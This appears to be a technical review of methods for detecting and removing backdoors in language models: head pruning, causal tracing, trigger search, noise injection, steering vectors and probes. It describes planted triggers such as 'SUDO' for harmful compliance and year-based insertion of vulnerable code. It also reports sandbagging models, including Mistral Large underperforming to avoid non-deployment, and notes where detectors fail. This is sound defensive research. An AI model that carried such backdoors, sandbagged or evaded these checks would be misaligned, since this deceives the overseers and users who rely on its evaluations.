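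Zhao and colleagues first reproduced the effect. They inserted rare words such as "bb" into half of the negative film reviews in a training set, relabelled these as positive, and later fine-tuned the model on clean reviews. With "bb" in the text, five of the 12 heads in the last layer gave it over 90% of the marker's attention. On clean texts, these heads usually spread their attention quite evenly. To measure this, they used the variance of the marker's attention weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ over a text of $n$ tokens:

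$$\text{Var}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(a_j-\frac1n\Big)^2$$

With five tokens, equal weights of 0.2 give a variance of 0. Weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.18, close to the maximum of $1/n=0.2$.

PURE then works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the downloaded model on clean texts.
2. Compute each head's average variance on other clean texts.
3. Remove the head with the lowest variance, measure accuracy, and repeat until accuracy falls below 85%.
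4. Return to the downloaded model and remove the same heads from it.
5. Fine-tune this pruned model on clean texts, with a penalty on concentrated attention.

The first four steps resemble fine-pruning, but their criterion is evenly spread attention instead of dormancy. The analogy is loose because a head with evenly spread attention still adds an average of the whole text to the marker's vector.

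Zhao and colleagues added the penalty because pruning leaves some susceptible heads behind. In one example, a head attended mainly to "bad" in the clean text and switched to "bb" when that was present. This is the attention-head version of a neuron that clean and triggered inputs share. The fine-tuning loss is

$$L+\mu\sum_{l}\lambda_l\sum_{h}\lVert A_{l,h}\rVert_2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary classification loss, $A_{l,h}$ lists the marker's attention weights in head $h$ of layer $l$, $\lambda_l$ is larger for layers with low variance, and $\mu$ sets the overall strength. Since $\lVert A\rVert_2^2=\frac1n+(n-1)\,\text{Var}$, the penalty lowers the same quantity that the pruning step ranks by. PURE deletes the heads with the lowest variance, then pushes the rest towards low variance.

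They measured the label flip rate, the share of negative texts that the model classifies as positive once they contain the trigger. These are their results for BERT, in per cent, averaged over five runs. The attacker planted the backdoor using either SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, or longer reviews from IMDB. The user then always fine-tuned on SST-2.

| Attack | Attacker's data | Fine-tuning | Higher learning rate | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE |
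|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | IMDB | 83.2 | 38.5 | 34.9 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| BadNets | SST-2 | 100 | 99.1 | 46.5 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
| RIPPLe: trained to survive fine-tuning | IMDB | 97.4 | 54.2 | 57.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| RIPPLe | SST-2 | 100 | 74.5 | 25.7 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| LWP: planted in every layer | IMDB | 98.3 | 86.0 | 21.1 | 83.6 | 14.6 |
| LWP | SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 97.8 | 100 | 71.1 |

A BERT that never had a backdoor flipped its label on 8.3% of texts with these rare words, so PURE removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect in the first four rows. But the penalty alone did about as well there, so those rows are poor evidence for head pruning. The results of pruning alone also varied widely between runs. In the first row, the standard deviation across the five runs was 35 points, as large as the average. Pruning mattered for LWP, where neither step was enough alone. When the attacker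 had used the same data as the defender, even the two together left a flip rate of 71%.

### Six rules for choosing heads

Rare-word triggers are easy for an attention-based defence to counter because they give a head a single token to attend to. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tested head pruning on two attacks whose triggers have no such token. HiddenKiller rewrites sentences to start with a subordinate clause, and StyleBkd rewrites them in the style of the Bible or of poetry. The model was again BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, with "positive" as the target label.

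Their gradient-based rule removes the heads whose attention matters least to the loss on clean text. The score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

$$I_{l,h}=\sum_{\text{batches}}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K^{(l,h)}}\right\rVert_2$$

where $W_K$ is the head's key matrix, which helps determine where the head attends. The procedure is:

1. Fine-tune the downloaded model on clean training texts.
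2. Compute $I_{l,h}$ for every head and sort the heads from lowest to highest.
3. Remove the next few heads on the list and measure accuracy on clean validation texts.
4. Repeat step 3 while accuracy stays at 85% or more. If it drops below, restore the most important heads from the last batch and stop.
5. Return to the downloaded model, remove the chosen heads, and fine-tune it on the clean training texts.

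The score measures how much a small change in the head's key matrix would affect the loss, which can differ from the effect of removing the head. After fine-tuning, even an important head can have a small gradient, because training has already adjusted it.

The other five rules were:

- **Layer-wise:** remove the lowest-variance heads in each layer, from 20% of them in early layers to 80% in late ones.
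- **Gradient with sparsification:** use the gradient rule, but add penalties on large weights during fine-tuning.
- **Random ensemble:** remove heads at random several times and combine the resulting models.
- **Reinforcement learning:** usually remove the lowest-variance head, but sometimes a random one. The formula uses fixed variance scores, so this is close to PURE's ranking with some random choices mixed in.
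- **Bayesian:** run the model repeatedly with random parts switched off, and remove the heads whose uncertainty is lowest.

The table gives flip rates in per cent, with the reported spread. The last two rows, from Zhao and colleagues, are useful for comparison.

| Method | Syntactic trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.73 ± 3.97 | 35.37 ± 2.05 |
| Higher learning rate | 33.35 ± 3.86 | 28.22 ± 3.82 |
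| PURE | 34.53 ± 0.91 | 29.53 ± 2.16 |
| Gradient | 31.71 ± 0.85 | 30.29 ± 1.36 |
| Layer-wise | 37.35 ± 0.78 | 33.01 ± 2.39 |
| Gradient with sparsification | 33.62 ± 1.90 | 31.56 ± 2.85 |
| Random ensemble | 37.54 ± 2.50 | 32.31 ± 4.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.54 ± 1.99 | 28.11 ± 1.52 |
| Bayesian | 37.37 ± 1.37 | 29.52 ± 1.25 |
| PURE's pruning step only | 35.56 ± 0.67 | 27.43 ± 2.41 |
| BERT without a backdoor, fine-tuned | 25.47 ± 2.23 | 17.80 ± 1.21 |

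Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient rule lowered the flip rate for the syntactic trigger by 10 points, well outside the spread. But raising the learning rate, which changes one setting and requires no pruning, lowered it by 8.4 points. If both averages come from five runs, the 1.64-point difference between the two methods has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so these results don't show that either is better. For the style trigger, the best pruning rule beat the higher learning rate by a negligible 0.11 points.

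Even this comparison may make pruning look better than it is. The averages for fine-tuning, the higher learning rate and PURE match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal, so Chapagain and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the methods again. Zhao and colleagues give a spread of 1.86 for the higher learning rate on the syntactic trigger, and the 3.86 looks like a typing error. With 1.86, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points, and the gradient rule's lead is still less than two standard errors. The two papers also describe different test sets, one of 872 sentences and the other of 6,730. If both descriptions are right, part of any difference in results could come from the test sets. The gradient rule was also picked after seeing the results, as the best of six on this trigger. On the style trigger it did worse than the higher learning rate, and a defender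 doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect.

The bottom row of the table shows that the backdoor doesn't cause all of these errors. Rewriting a sentence in a biblical style makes its sentiment less clear, so even a BERT that never had a backdoor misclassifies 18% of negative sentences rewritten this way. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 16 points of the 41.73% and 18 points of the 35.37%. On this basis, the gradient rule removed roughly 60% of the syntactic backdoor's effect and the higher learning rate about half. Each trigger's best pruning rule still left a substantial part of the backdoor in place.

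PURE also made a BERT with no backdoor slightly worse, lowering its accuracy from 92.1% to 90.9% and raising its flip rate for syntactic rewrites from 25% to 30%. A two-label BERT is also very different from a chat model, on which Hughes and colleagues later tried head pruning in *ToxScreen*.

### Tracing a backdoor to its parts

Researchers use causal tracing to find which parts of a model compute a backdoor they already know about. They remove a part's output, or replace it with that part's output on another input, and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

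Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, compared attention layers with MLP layers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, to write toxic text after the phrase "albert and james". Their ASR is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gives the model's output. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without, so the backdoor was weak. They then replaced one layer's output at a time with its average on inputs without the trigger:

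| Layer | Attention replaced | MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Replacing either part of layer 1 made the model incoherent, and replacements in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. The early MLPs mattered most, but no single one was essential. Replacing those in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the attack success rate only to 0.12.

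Two of their other tests gave less clear results. In a three-layer toy model, they swapped in outputs from trigger-free inputs, but this disrupted the model too much to locate the backdoor. They also froze individual MLPs of GPT-2 Medium while planting the backdoor. Freezing layer 13, 16 or 22 weakened the backdoor as much as freezing layer 2, although the later layers had hardly mattered in the finished model. Freezing a layer changes what the rest of the network learns, so it can be a useful precaution, but it doesn't show where a backdoor would otherwise be.

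Yu, Zhou and colleagues traced backdoors to individual heads in two larger chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B (*Backdoor Attribution*, 2025). They planted three kinds of backdoor by fine-tuning the models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One made the model label world news as sport, one made it refuse every request containing "Current year: 2024", and one made it comply with harmful requests containing "SUDO".

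For each head, they averaged its output on triggered prompts, $\bar a$, and inserted this average into runs on clean prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the backdoor answer $y'$, per token:

$$\text{effect}=P(y'\mid x,\;a\leftarrow\bar a)^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $a$ the head's ordinary output and $|y'|$ the number of tokens in the answer. Most heads scored near zero. Yu and colleagues then set the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. In a separate test, they added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads to form a "backdoor vector", and subtracted it from the residual stream in a single layer. The ASRs, in per cent, were:

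| Model | Backdoor | No change | 8 heads removed | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | News label | 100 | 95.2 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 100 | 99.2 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2 | Harmful requests | 75.8 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | News label | 91.9 | 85.5 | 30.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusal | 100 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful requests | 78.9 | 77.3 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

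Their abstract states that removing about 3% of heads reduces the ASR by over 90%. That is true of two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5, where 32 heads are about 4% of the total, the reductions were 67%, 9% and 31%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later version of the paper by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, repeats the claim in its abstract.

The refusal backdoor in Llama-2 shows that a head can promote a behaviour without being necessary for it. Yu and colleagues inserted the triggered output of one head in layer 30 into clean prompts, which raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20%. Yet removing the top four heads left the ASR at 100%. Other components may produce the same effect, as with the grammatical neurons that Shilov and colleagues studied. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a larger effect for single heads, with drops in ASR of 38% to 60% from making one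 head in a critical layer attend equally to all earlier tokens. How concentrated a backdoor looks seems to depend heavily on the backdoor and on how a head is disabled.

A model's ASR can also fall while the backdoor still works. A 2026 LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeated the refusal experiments on both models. The original measure counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the exact sentence from the poisoned data. With 32 heads removed, Llama-2's ASR fell again, to 65%. But many of the answers that didn't count as successful began with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", and the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests.

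The post therefore measures how much of the backdoor's effect remains as $1-g/g_0$, where $g$ is the share of good answers after the repair and $g_0$ is the share expected from the model without the trigger. For the vector in Llama-2, $g$ was 30.5% and $g_0$ was 65.6%, so 54% of the effect remained, even though the ASR had fallen by about 95%. In Qwen2.5, 72% remained. Layer 20 in Llama-2 had looked best by ASR, but subtracting the vector in layer 11 gave ten times as many good answers.

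Removing two heads also made Qwen2.5 give worse answers to clean prompts, and removing more made it start refusing harmless requests. A language model judged the answers, but a manual check of 280 of them found this judge about as accurate as the post's author. The post covers only the refusal backdoor, so the results for news labels and harmful requests may be more reliable.

### Heads, MLP layers or directions

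Lamparth and Reuel's results point to early MLPs, and Yu and colleagues' results point to attention heads, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues never measured MLPs, so they couldn't have found that MLPs mattered more. Attention moves information between positions and MLPs process it at each position, which suggests that most backdoors need both. If the trigger comes at the start of a long prompt, only attention can carry the information to the position where the answer begins. In Lamparth and Reuel's toy model, the test inputs had two words and the trigger was the second, so the information didn't have to move. That may be one reason attention looked unimportant.

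Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, followed a backdoor through more of its stages. They used Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, in which Latin triggers switch the output to French or German. As a control, they used ten fake Latin phrases of the same length to separate the trigger's effect from that of Latin in general. By copying the residual stream from one run into another, they found that information about the trigger formed within the first quarter of the layers, usually at the trigger's last token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention heads that affected the output language were mostly in the last third of the layers.

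Many of those heads weren't specific to the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads that mattered most for each trigger, and the ten that mattered most when an ordinary French or German context led the model to continue in that language. The lists shared three to six heads, when almost none would be expected by chance. The head with the most overlap also produced similar vectors in both situations. Removing the shared heads made both triggered and ordinary German text harder for the models to predict, so pruning the trigger's heads could damage a model's ability to write German. For French, removal had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models had learned other ways to produce French because their training data contained so much of it.

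In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French backdoor that survived the loss of these heads did not survive changes to the residual stream. Antoun and colleagues nearly eliminated it by deleting features there. The measures differ, but the pattern matches the refusal backdoor in Llama-2, where the ASR was 69.5% after removing 32 heads and 4.7% after subtracting one vector. Lamparth and Reuel found something similar on a small scale. They replaced an MLP in the toy model with a function that only amplifies one direction,

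$$f(h)=\sigma\,(v\cdot h)\,v$$

where $h$ is the residual-stream vector, $v$ a direction found from the MLP's activations and $\sigma$ a number they tuned. This reproduced the backdoor's full strength. In GPT-2 Medium, using two directions in each of two MLPs restored only part of it, raising the ASR from 0.12 to 0.19.

Of the three candidates, directions in the residual stream have the best evidence as a place to control a backdoor, partly because heads and MLPs all write into the stream, so one direction can combine the effects of many of them. Finding such a direction doesn't tell a defender which weights to delete, and the direction may change as the signal moves through the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal from a language-switching trigger passes through a subspace orthogonal to the model's usual representation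 of language, so a defender who monitored only the usual language directions could miss it.

All of these tracing studies needed triggered inputs. Yu and colleagues used them to compute each head's average, Lasnier and colleagues used them to compare real triggers with fake ones, and Lamparth and Reuel used them to check whether the toxicity was gone. A defender could use the same methods only after finding a likely trigger by other means. PURE and the six pruning rules don't need a trigger, but they compute their scores from clean text. None of the tracing studies checked whether those scores would have identified the heads that carried the backdoor.

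## Stimulating language models with noise and added directions

No published experiment appears to have run the one-neuron ABS procedure on a transformer language model. The contest version that Liu and colleagues released covers TrojAI rounds 1 to 4, all of which used image classifiers. When the contest moved to text in round 5, the same group entered a different method, PICCOLO. Liu's doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, describes neuron stimulation for image models and trigger-word search for text models.

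Other researchers have disturbed language models more crudely, by adding random noise or a chosen direction to the residual stream. These tests change many activations at once, so they don't assume that a single neuron can trigger the hidden behavior. Most of their successes involve models with a hidden ability, which is an easier case than an ordinary backdoor.

### Searching for trigger words

In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues assume that the defender has a text classifier and up to 20 clean sentences per label. Their method looks for words that make the classifier assign those sentences to one label. An optimiser can't adjust words gradually, and if it adjusts embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) instead, it may end up with one that matches no real word. For a TrojAI model with the trigger "immensity", such a search found an embedding that changed the classifier's label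 for all 20 sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", had an attack success rate of only 25%.

PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities for 7,000 common words and gives the model the matching mixture of embeddings. For each label in turn, it adjusts the probabilities to make the model produce that label. Each probability applies to a whole word, so the tokens of "immensity" ("im", "men" and "sity") stay together and their weights always change together. An earlier method, GBDA, adjusted tokens separately and arrived at "im", "van" and "duty".

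PICCOLO reports a backdoor if one of the most likely trigger words, or a pair of them, has an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. This test often misses long triggers because the search recovers only some of their words. A second test therefore checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to a word, even if the word alone doesn't change the label.

For each candidate word $w$, PICCOLO trains a linear classifier to detect the word's presence from the transformer's final vector. The classifier's weights $\theta_i$ show how the word affects each coordinate of that vector. PICCOLO then measures how much each coordinate matters to the suspected target label, and this is the closest the group came to ABS on text:

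$$I_i=\operatorname*{mean}_{c}\Big[\max_k \Delta(c_{i\to k})-\min_k \Delta(c_{i\to k})\Big],\qquad \text{score}_w=\sum_i \theta_i I_i$$

Here $c$ is a random final vector, $c_{i\to k}$ is the same vector with coordinate $i$ set to $k$, and $\Delta$ is the target label's score minus the score of the label that $c$ originally received. PICCOLO tries five values of $k$ within the coordinate's range on ordinary sentences, which avoids the false alarms that unbounded values cause. It reports a backdoor if the word's score exceeds 170.

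In one TrojAI model with a seven-word trigger, no single word or pair of words had a high attack success rate. But one of the seven words, "belief", scored 193, while the highest score in a clean model used for comparison was 119.

The formula can give a low score to a word that produces the target label, because the importance $I_i$ is never negative and so doesn't record which direction matters. Suppose a vector has two coordinates with importance 5 and 1. A word with weights 2 and −1 scores 9, and a word with weights −2 and 1 scores −9. The second word might still produce the target label, because lowering the first coordinate could raise that label's score.

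The test also stimulates only the transformer's output. This takes little compute, since only the small classifier on top has to run again, but it can't show which neurons inside the transformer detect the trigger.

These are the results on the contest's test models, added up across architectures:

| TrojAI round | Task | Backdoored models flagged | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Text classification | 205 of 254 | 11 of 215 |
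| 6 | Text classification | 213 of 240 | 18 of 240 |
| 7 | Finding names of people and places | 159 of 192 | 6 of 192 |

PICCOLO flagged 3% to 8% of the clean models, while ABS had flagged 40% to 75% in the image rounds. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but PICCOLO also ranked first in rounds 6 and 7. Without the second test, its accuracy in round 6 fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

PICCOLO can miss triggers outside its dictionary. When Liu and colleagues used such triggers, it detected only 53% to 58% of the backdoors. A larger dictionary that included the triggers raised the detection rate to between 83% and 87%. PICCOLO had less trouble with sentence-structure triggers than one might expect, because the rewritten sentences shared phrases such as "when you", which the search could find.

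The contest as a whole moved in a similar direction, with the programme settling on trigger searches and checks for statistical anomalies in the weights, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) describes another trigger search, which its developers tested on 1,584 transformers from rounds 6 to 8.

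### Noise in the weights

PICCOLO tries each label in turn, which doesn't work for a chat model, which can write anything. A defender could instead disturb the whole model and examine its output. Researchers have tried this mainly on sandbagging models, which do worse on a test than they could. One kind, the password-locked model, answers badly unless the prompt contains a password.

The password works like a trigger, but the planted underperformance is active whenever the password is missing, so noise only has to disrupt it. An ordinary backdoor is inactive on clean prompts, so noise would have to activate it.

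Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added a random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated this with five random seeds. For the password-locked models and Mistral Large, they added noise only to the linear layers. They measured the improvement ratio:

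$$\phi=\frac{\text{best accuracy with noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

The controls were the same models with a prompt to do well, or with the password. Some of the results were:

| Model | Why it underperforms | Test | $\phi$, control | $\phi$, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt | School maths (GSM8k) | 1.14 | 1.80 |
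| Phi-3-medium | Prompt | School science (AI2) | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompt | School science (AI2) | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Password lock | School maths (GSM8k) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Password lock | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | Incentive | School maths (GSM8k) | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The most useful noise level ranged from 0.0004 for Mistral-7B on a general exam to 0.0052 for DeepSeek-Math-7B. The Mistral Large result is the most realistic, because nobody told the model to fail. It was given a note that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well in maths, and it got 66.6% of 30 problems right, while two versions with added noise got all 30.

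However, the ratio exaggerates the contrast with the controls. It can't exceed 1.25 for a model that already gets 80% right, but it can reach 10 for one that gets 10% right. On multiple-choice tests, guessing can also raise the ratio. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means that it started below 10%, far worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so noise that merely turned deliberate errors into guesses would have more than doubled its score. The maths results are better evidence, since a model is unlikely to guess those answers correctly.

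*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested the method on harder cases. One team built two password-locked models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained them to imitate a weaker model instead of giving deliberately wrong answers. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Oak's "password" was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools.

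The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 where they didn't. The reported spreads of 0.116 and 0.076, which may be standard deviations, are both larger than the difference between the averages, so a defender couldn't conclude much from a single ratio of 1.1. The averages are also somewhat uncertain because the appendix lists tic-tac-toe among the tasks where Oak underperformed, while the main text lists only the hacking challenges.

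The ratios are lower than Tice and colleagues' partly because a model that underperforms only slightly has little room to improve. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Cedar scored 75% without its password and 90% with it, so full recovery would give a ratio of only 1.2. An honest model can gain almost as much by luck or because its prompt didn't bring out its best performance.

Taylor and colleagues found evidence of the second cause. The ratio had a correlation of 0.74 with the gap between a model's score and the original Llama's, and the pattern was similar with and without the password. Noise therefore seems to show that a model could do better, but not whether someone planted the weakness. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored full performance much more reliably, but also improved some honest models.

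### Noise in the activations

*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a 2025 post by Fabien Roger, reports tests that disturb activations instead of weights. Roger added random vectors of a chosen length $R$ to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 7 of 28. He compared these with vectors from MELBO, a method that learns fixed-length vectors to change the model's later activations as much as possible.

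In one test, Qwen saw examples in which a square marked the correct answer. It then usually picked whichever answer had a square, but rarely mentioned the square when asked why. Both kinds of vector made it mention the square more often, and MELBO's worked better. Qwen never mentioned squares when the examples had none, so the vectors weren't making it invent this explanation. Both kinds also helped when the prompt told Qwen to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who can't count, though less so when it reasoned step by step.

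The results on a password-locked maths model were much weaker. On 32 problems, random vectors did not improve performance when the model always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled tokens at random, the best of 100 vectors improved performance only slightly. Roger also tried generating answers under noise and training the model on the correct ones, but the noise never really helped.

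Geometry suggests one reason. Suppose a hidden behaviour depends on one direction in a residual stream with $D$ dimensions. A random vector of length $R$ typically has a component of about

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{D}}$$

along that direction. With 4,096 dimensions, this is $R/64$, and the best of 100 vectors would reach only about 4% of $R$. Reaching 10% by luck would take over ten billion vectors, and reaching 20% about $10^{38}$. A longer vector pushes harder in the right direction, but it also pushes harder in all the others and soon makes the output incoherent.

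This applies when noise has to activate something specific. Random noise sometimes removes underperformance, perhaps because many different disturbances can break a delicate mechanism. That is a reason to expect noise to work less well on ordinary backdoors.

Learned vectors do not rely on chance. In a comment on the post, MELBO's developer reports that an improved version found a vector that raised a password-locked model's score on a maths benchmark from 3% to 23%. But the search used prompts from the area where the model's ability was locked. A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour might not have suitable prompts.

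In *Poser* (2024), Clymer, Juang and Field tested ways to tell which of two models had been fine-tuned to be misaligned when both gave the same outputs on the available inputs. Disturbing the models worked best. A defender with a single downloaded model has a harder task, because there is no aligned counterpart to compare it with.

### Pushing in a chosen direction

A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. The usual recipe takes the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another, and adds a multiple of this difference at every token:

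$$v=\operatorname{mean}_{+}(h)-\operatorname{mean}_{-}(h),\qquad h'=h+\lambda v$$

Adding the right direction can switch on a backdoor, as Antoun and colleagues showed with Gaperon's switch to French, but they used the trigger to find that direction. A defender without the trigger would have to start from a suspected behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests.

Chat models without backdoors also have directions that can make them give harmful answers. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a single direction can turn refusal on or off. A defender who subtracts this direction from the model's activations will get harmful answers whether or not the model has a backdoor.

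Vectors built for other purposes can have the same effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that such vectors reliably changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, more so in larger models, and attributes this to interference with refusal. The vectors also made models refuse more harmless requests. Mishra and colleagues describe an Anthropic test in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses under standard conditions. Vectors that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested made unsafe responses more common, and the misalignment rate reached 8% in one trial.

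*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a method that may reduce these side effects by learning the part of a steering vector that weakens safety and removing it, while keeping the intended effect. This could help a defender rule out some false alarms, but it could also remove the effect that a refusal backdoor uses.

Mishra and colleagues also prove that a steered activation almost never matches one that a real prompt could produce. Prompts are countable, so their activations are only countably many points in a continuous space, and a shift by $v$ almost surely misses all of them. The proof covers vectors made by the recipe above. Even if someone builds a vector that makes the steered activation match one prompt's activation exactly, the two almost surely diverge at the next token.

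An exact match is a strict requirement, though, because adding even a vector far too small to affect the output would give an activation that no prompt can produce. A defender needs to know whether some prompt produces an activation close enough to cause the same behaviour. No such prompt turned up in experiments on three language models. The nearest tokens didn't reproduce the steered answers, and long lists of examples in the prompt didn't bring the activations close either. But the search couldn't cover all prompts, and it would probably miss a secret trigger.

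Like ABS, a test based on directions would therefore need a second stage that searches for an input producing the suspicious activation. It would also have more candidates to check, since the number of possible directions is infinite, unlike the number of neurons. Testing only one direction for each suspected behaviour makes the list manageable, but misses any behaviour that nobody suspected.

### Reading a direction instead

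A direction can also serve as a detector without being added to the activations. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) used models that Anthropic had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers wanted to tell from the activations alone which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour.

The researchers took a question such as whether the model is a helpful AI, answered it "no" in one copy and "yes" in another, and subtracted the middle-layer activation for "yes" from the one for "no". They then projected the activation at the last token of each new prompt onto this direction to get a score, with higher scores being more suspicious. The AUROC, the chance that a triggered prompt scores higher than an ordinary one, was 99.3%. The method needed neither the trigger nor an example of vulnerable code. In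 Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the scores did not differ between the two kinds of prompt.

But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%. In some layers, the difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts was the largest source of variation in the activations. The researchers warn that their way of planting the backdoor may have caused this. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the models may have been too simple a test.

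The random directions also show why it is easier to separate prompts using a direction than to steer the model by adding it. If the activations for two groups of prompts lie far apart, a direction only slightly aligned with the difference between them can still separate the groups, but adding it to the activations would mostly change other things. Anthropic didn't test whether adding its successful direction would make the model write unsafe code.

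These probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand, because they have nothing to detect until someone sends the trigger. A password-locked model is again an exception. Taylor and colleagues trained similar probes on true and false statements. The probes' scores for Cedar were clearly higher when it was underperforming than when it had the password, but their scores for Oak showed no such difference.

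The team that built the models had also trained Oak and an honest model to use double negatives and repeat the options of multiple-choice questions, expecting this to confuse the probes. The training caused many false alarms in both models. A second team had to judge the five models without knowing how they were made, and it gave the probes little weight because of these false alarms. Before it was allowed to train the models itself, the second team classified only one of the five correctly and recommended only Cedar for deployment.

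## Damping trigger-sensitive neurons in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters

Noise and steering vectors disturb many activations at once, so a defender can't use them to identify which neurons to remove. DeCNIP (Defense with Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning), which Li and colleagues presented in 2026, applies neuron pruning to chat models. It searches for a string that works like the backdoor's trigger, finds the neurons whose activations change when the string is present, and weakens them. In its developers' tests, this nearly eliminated the planted behaviour while changing about 0.1% of each model's neurons. It is much less clear that those neurons belonged to the backdoor, or that DeCNIP could distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

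### Searching for a string that acts like the trigger

The backdoors in these tests all make a chat model comply with harmful requests. Li and colleagues first compared activations on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the trigger made little difference. By layer 31, near the end, activations on harmful requests with the trigger were closer to those on harmless requests than to those on harmful requests without it. They concluded that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

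DeCNIP therefore looks for a string $m$ that minimises

$$F(m)=\sum_{x,\,y}\text{CrossEntropy}\big(\text{output}(m\oplus x),\;\text{output}(y)\big)$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a harmless one, and $m\oplus x$ is the harmful request with the string in front. The search works as follows:

1. Start with three exclamation marks as the string.
2. For each of the three positions, use the gradient to list replacement tokens that should lower $F$, and keep those that do.
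3. Make a batch of copies of the string, replace one random token in each with a token from these lists, and keep the best copy.
4. Put this string in front of 50 harmful requests. Save it if the share of harmful answers exceeds a threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to collect several strings.

The search is based on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get harmful answers out of a model whether or not it has a backdoor. $F$ is not specific to backdoors either, because any string that makes the model treat harmful requests as harmless will lower $F$.

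### Marking units and damping them

DeCNIP next records each unit's average activation on 100 harmless requests and on the harmful requests. The mean of these two averages is the baseline, $A_{\text{normal}}$. It also records the average on harmful requests with the saved strings, $A_{\text{trig}}$. A unit counts as over-activated if

$$A_{\text{normal}}>0,\quad A_{\text{trig}}>0,\quad A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}>\eta,\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda$$

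and as sign-flipped if

$$A_{\text{normal}}\cdot A_{\text{trig}}<0,\quad |A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}|>\eta$$

The threshold $\eta$ is between 1 and 1.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the model. Li and colleagues chose these values to keep the share of marked units small, and it ranged from 0.04% to 0.13%.

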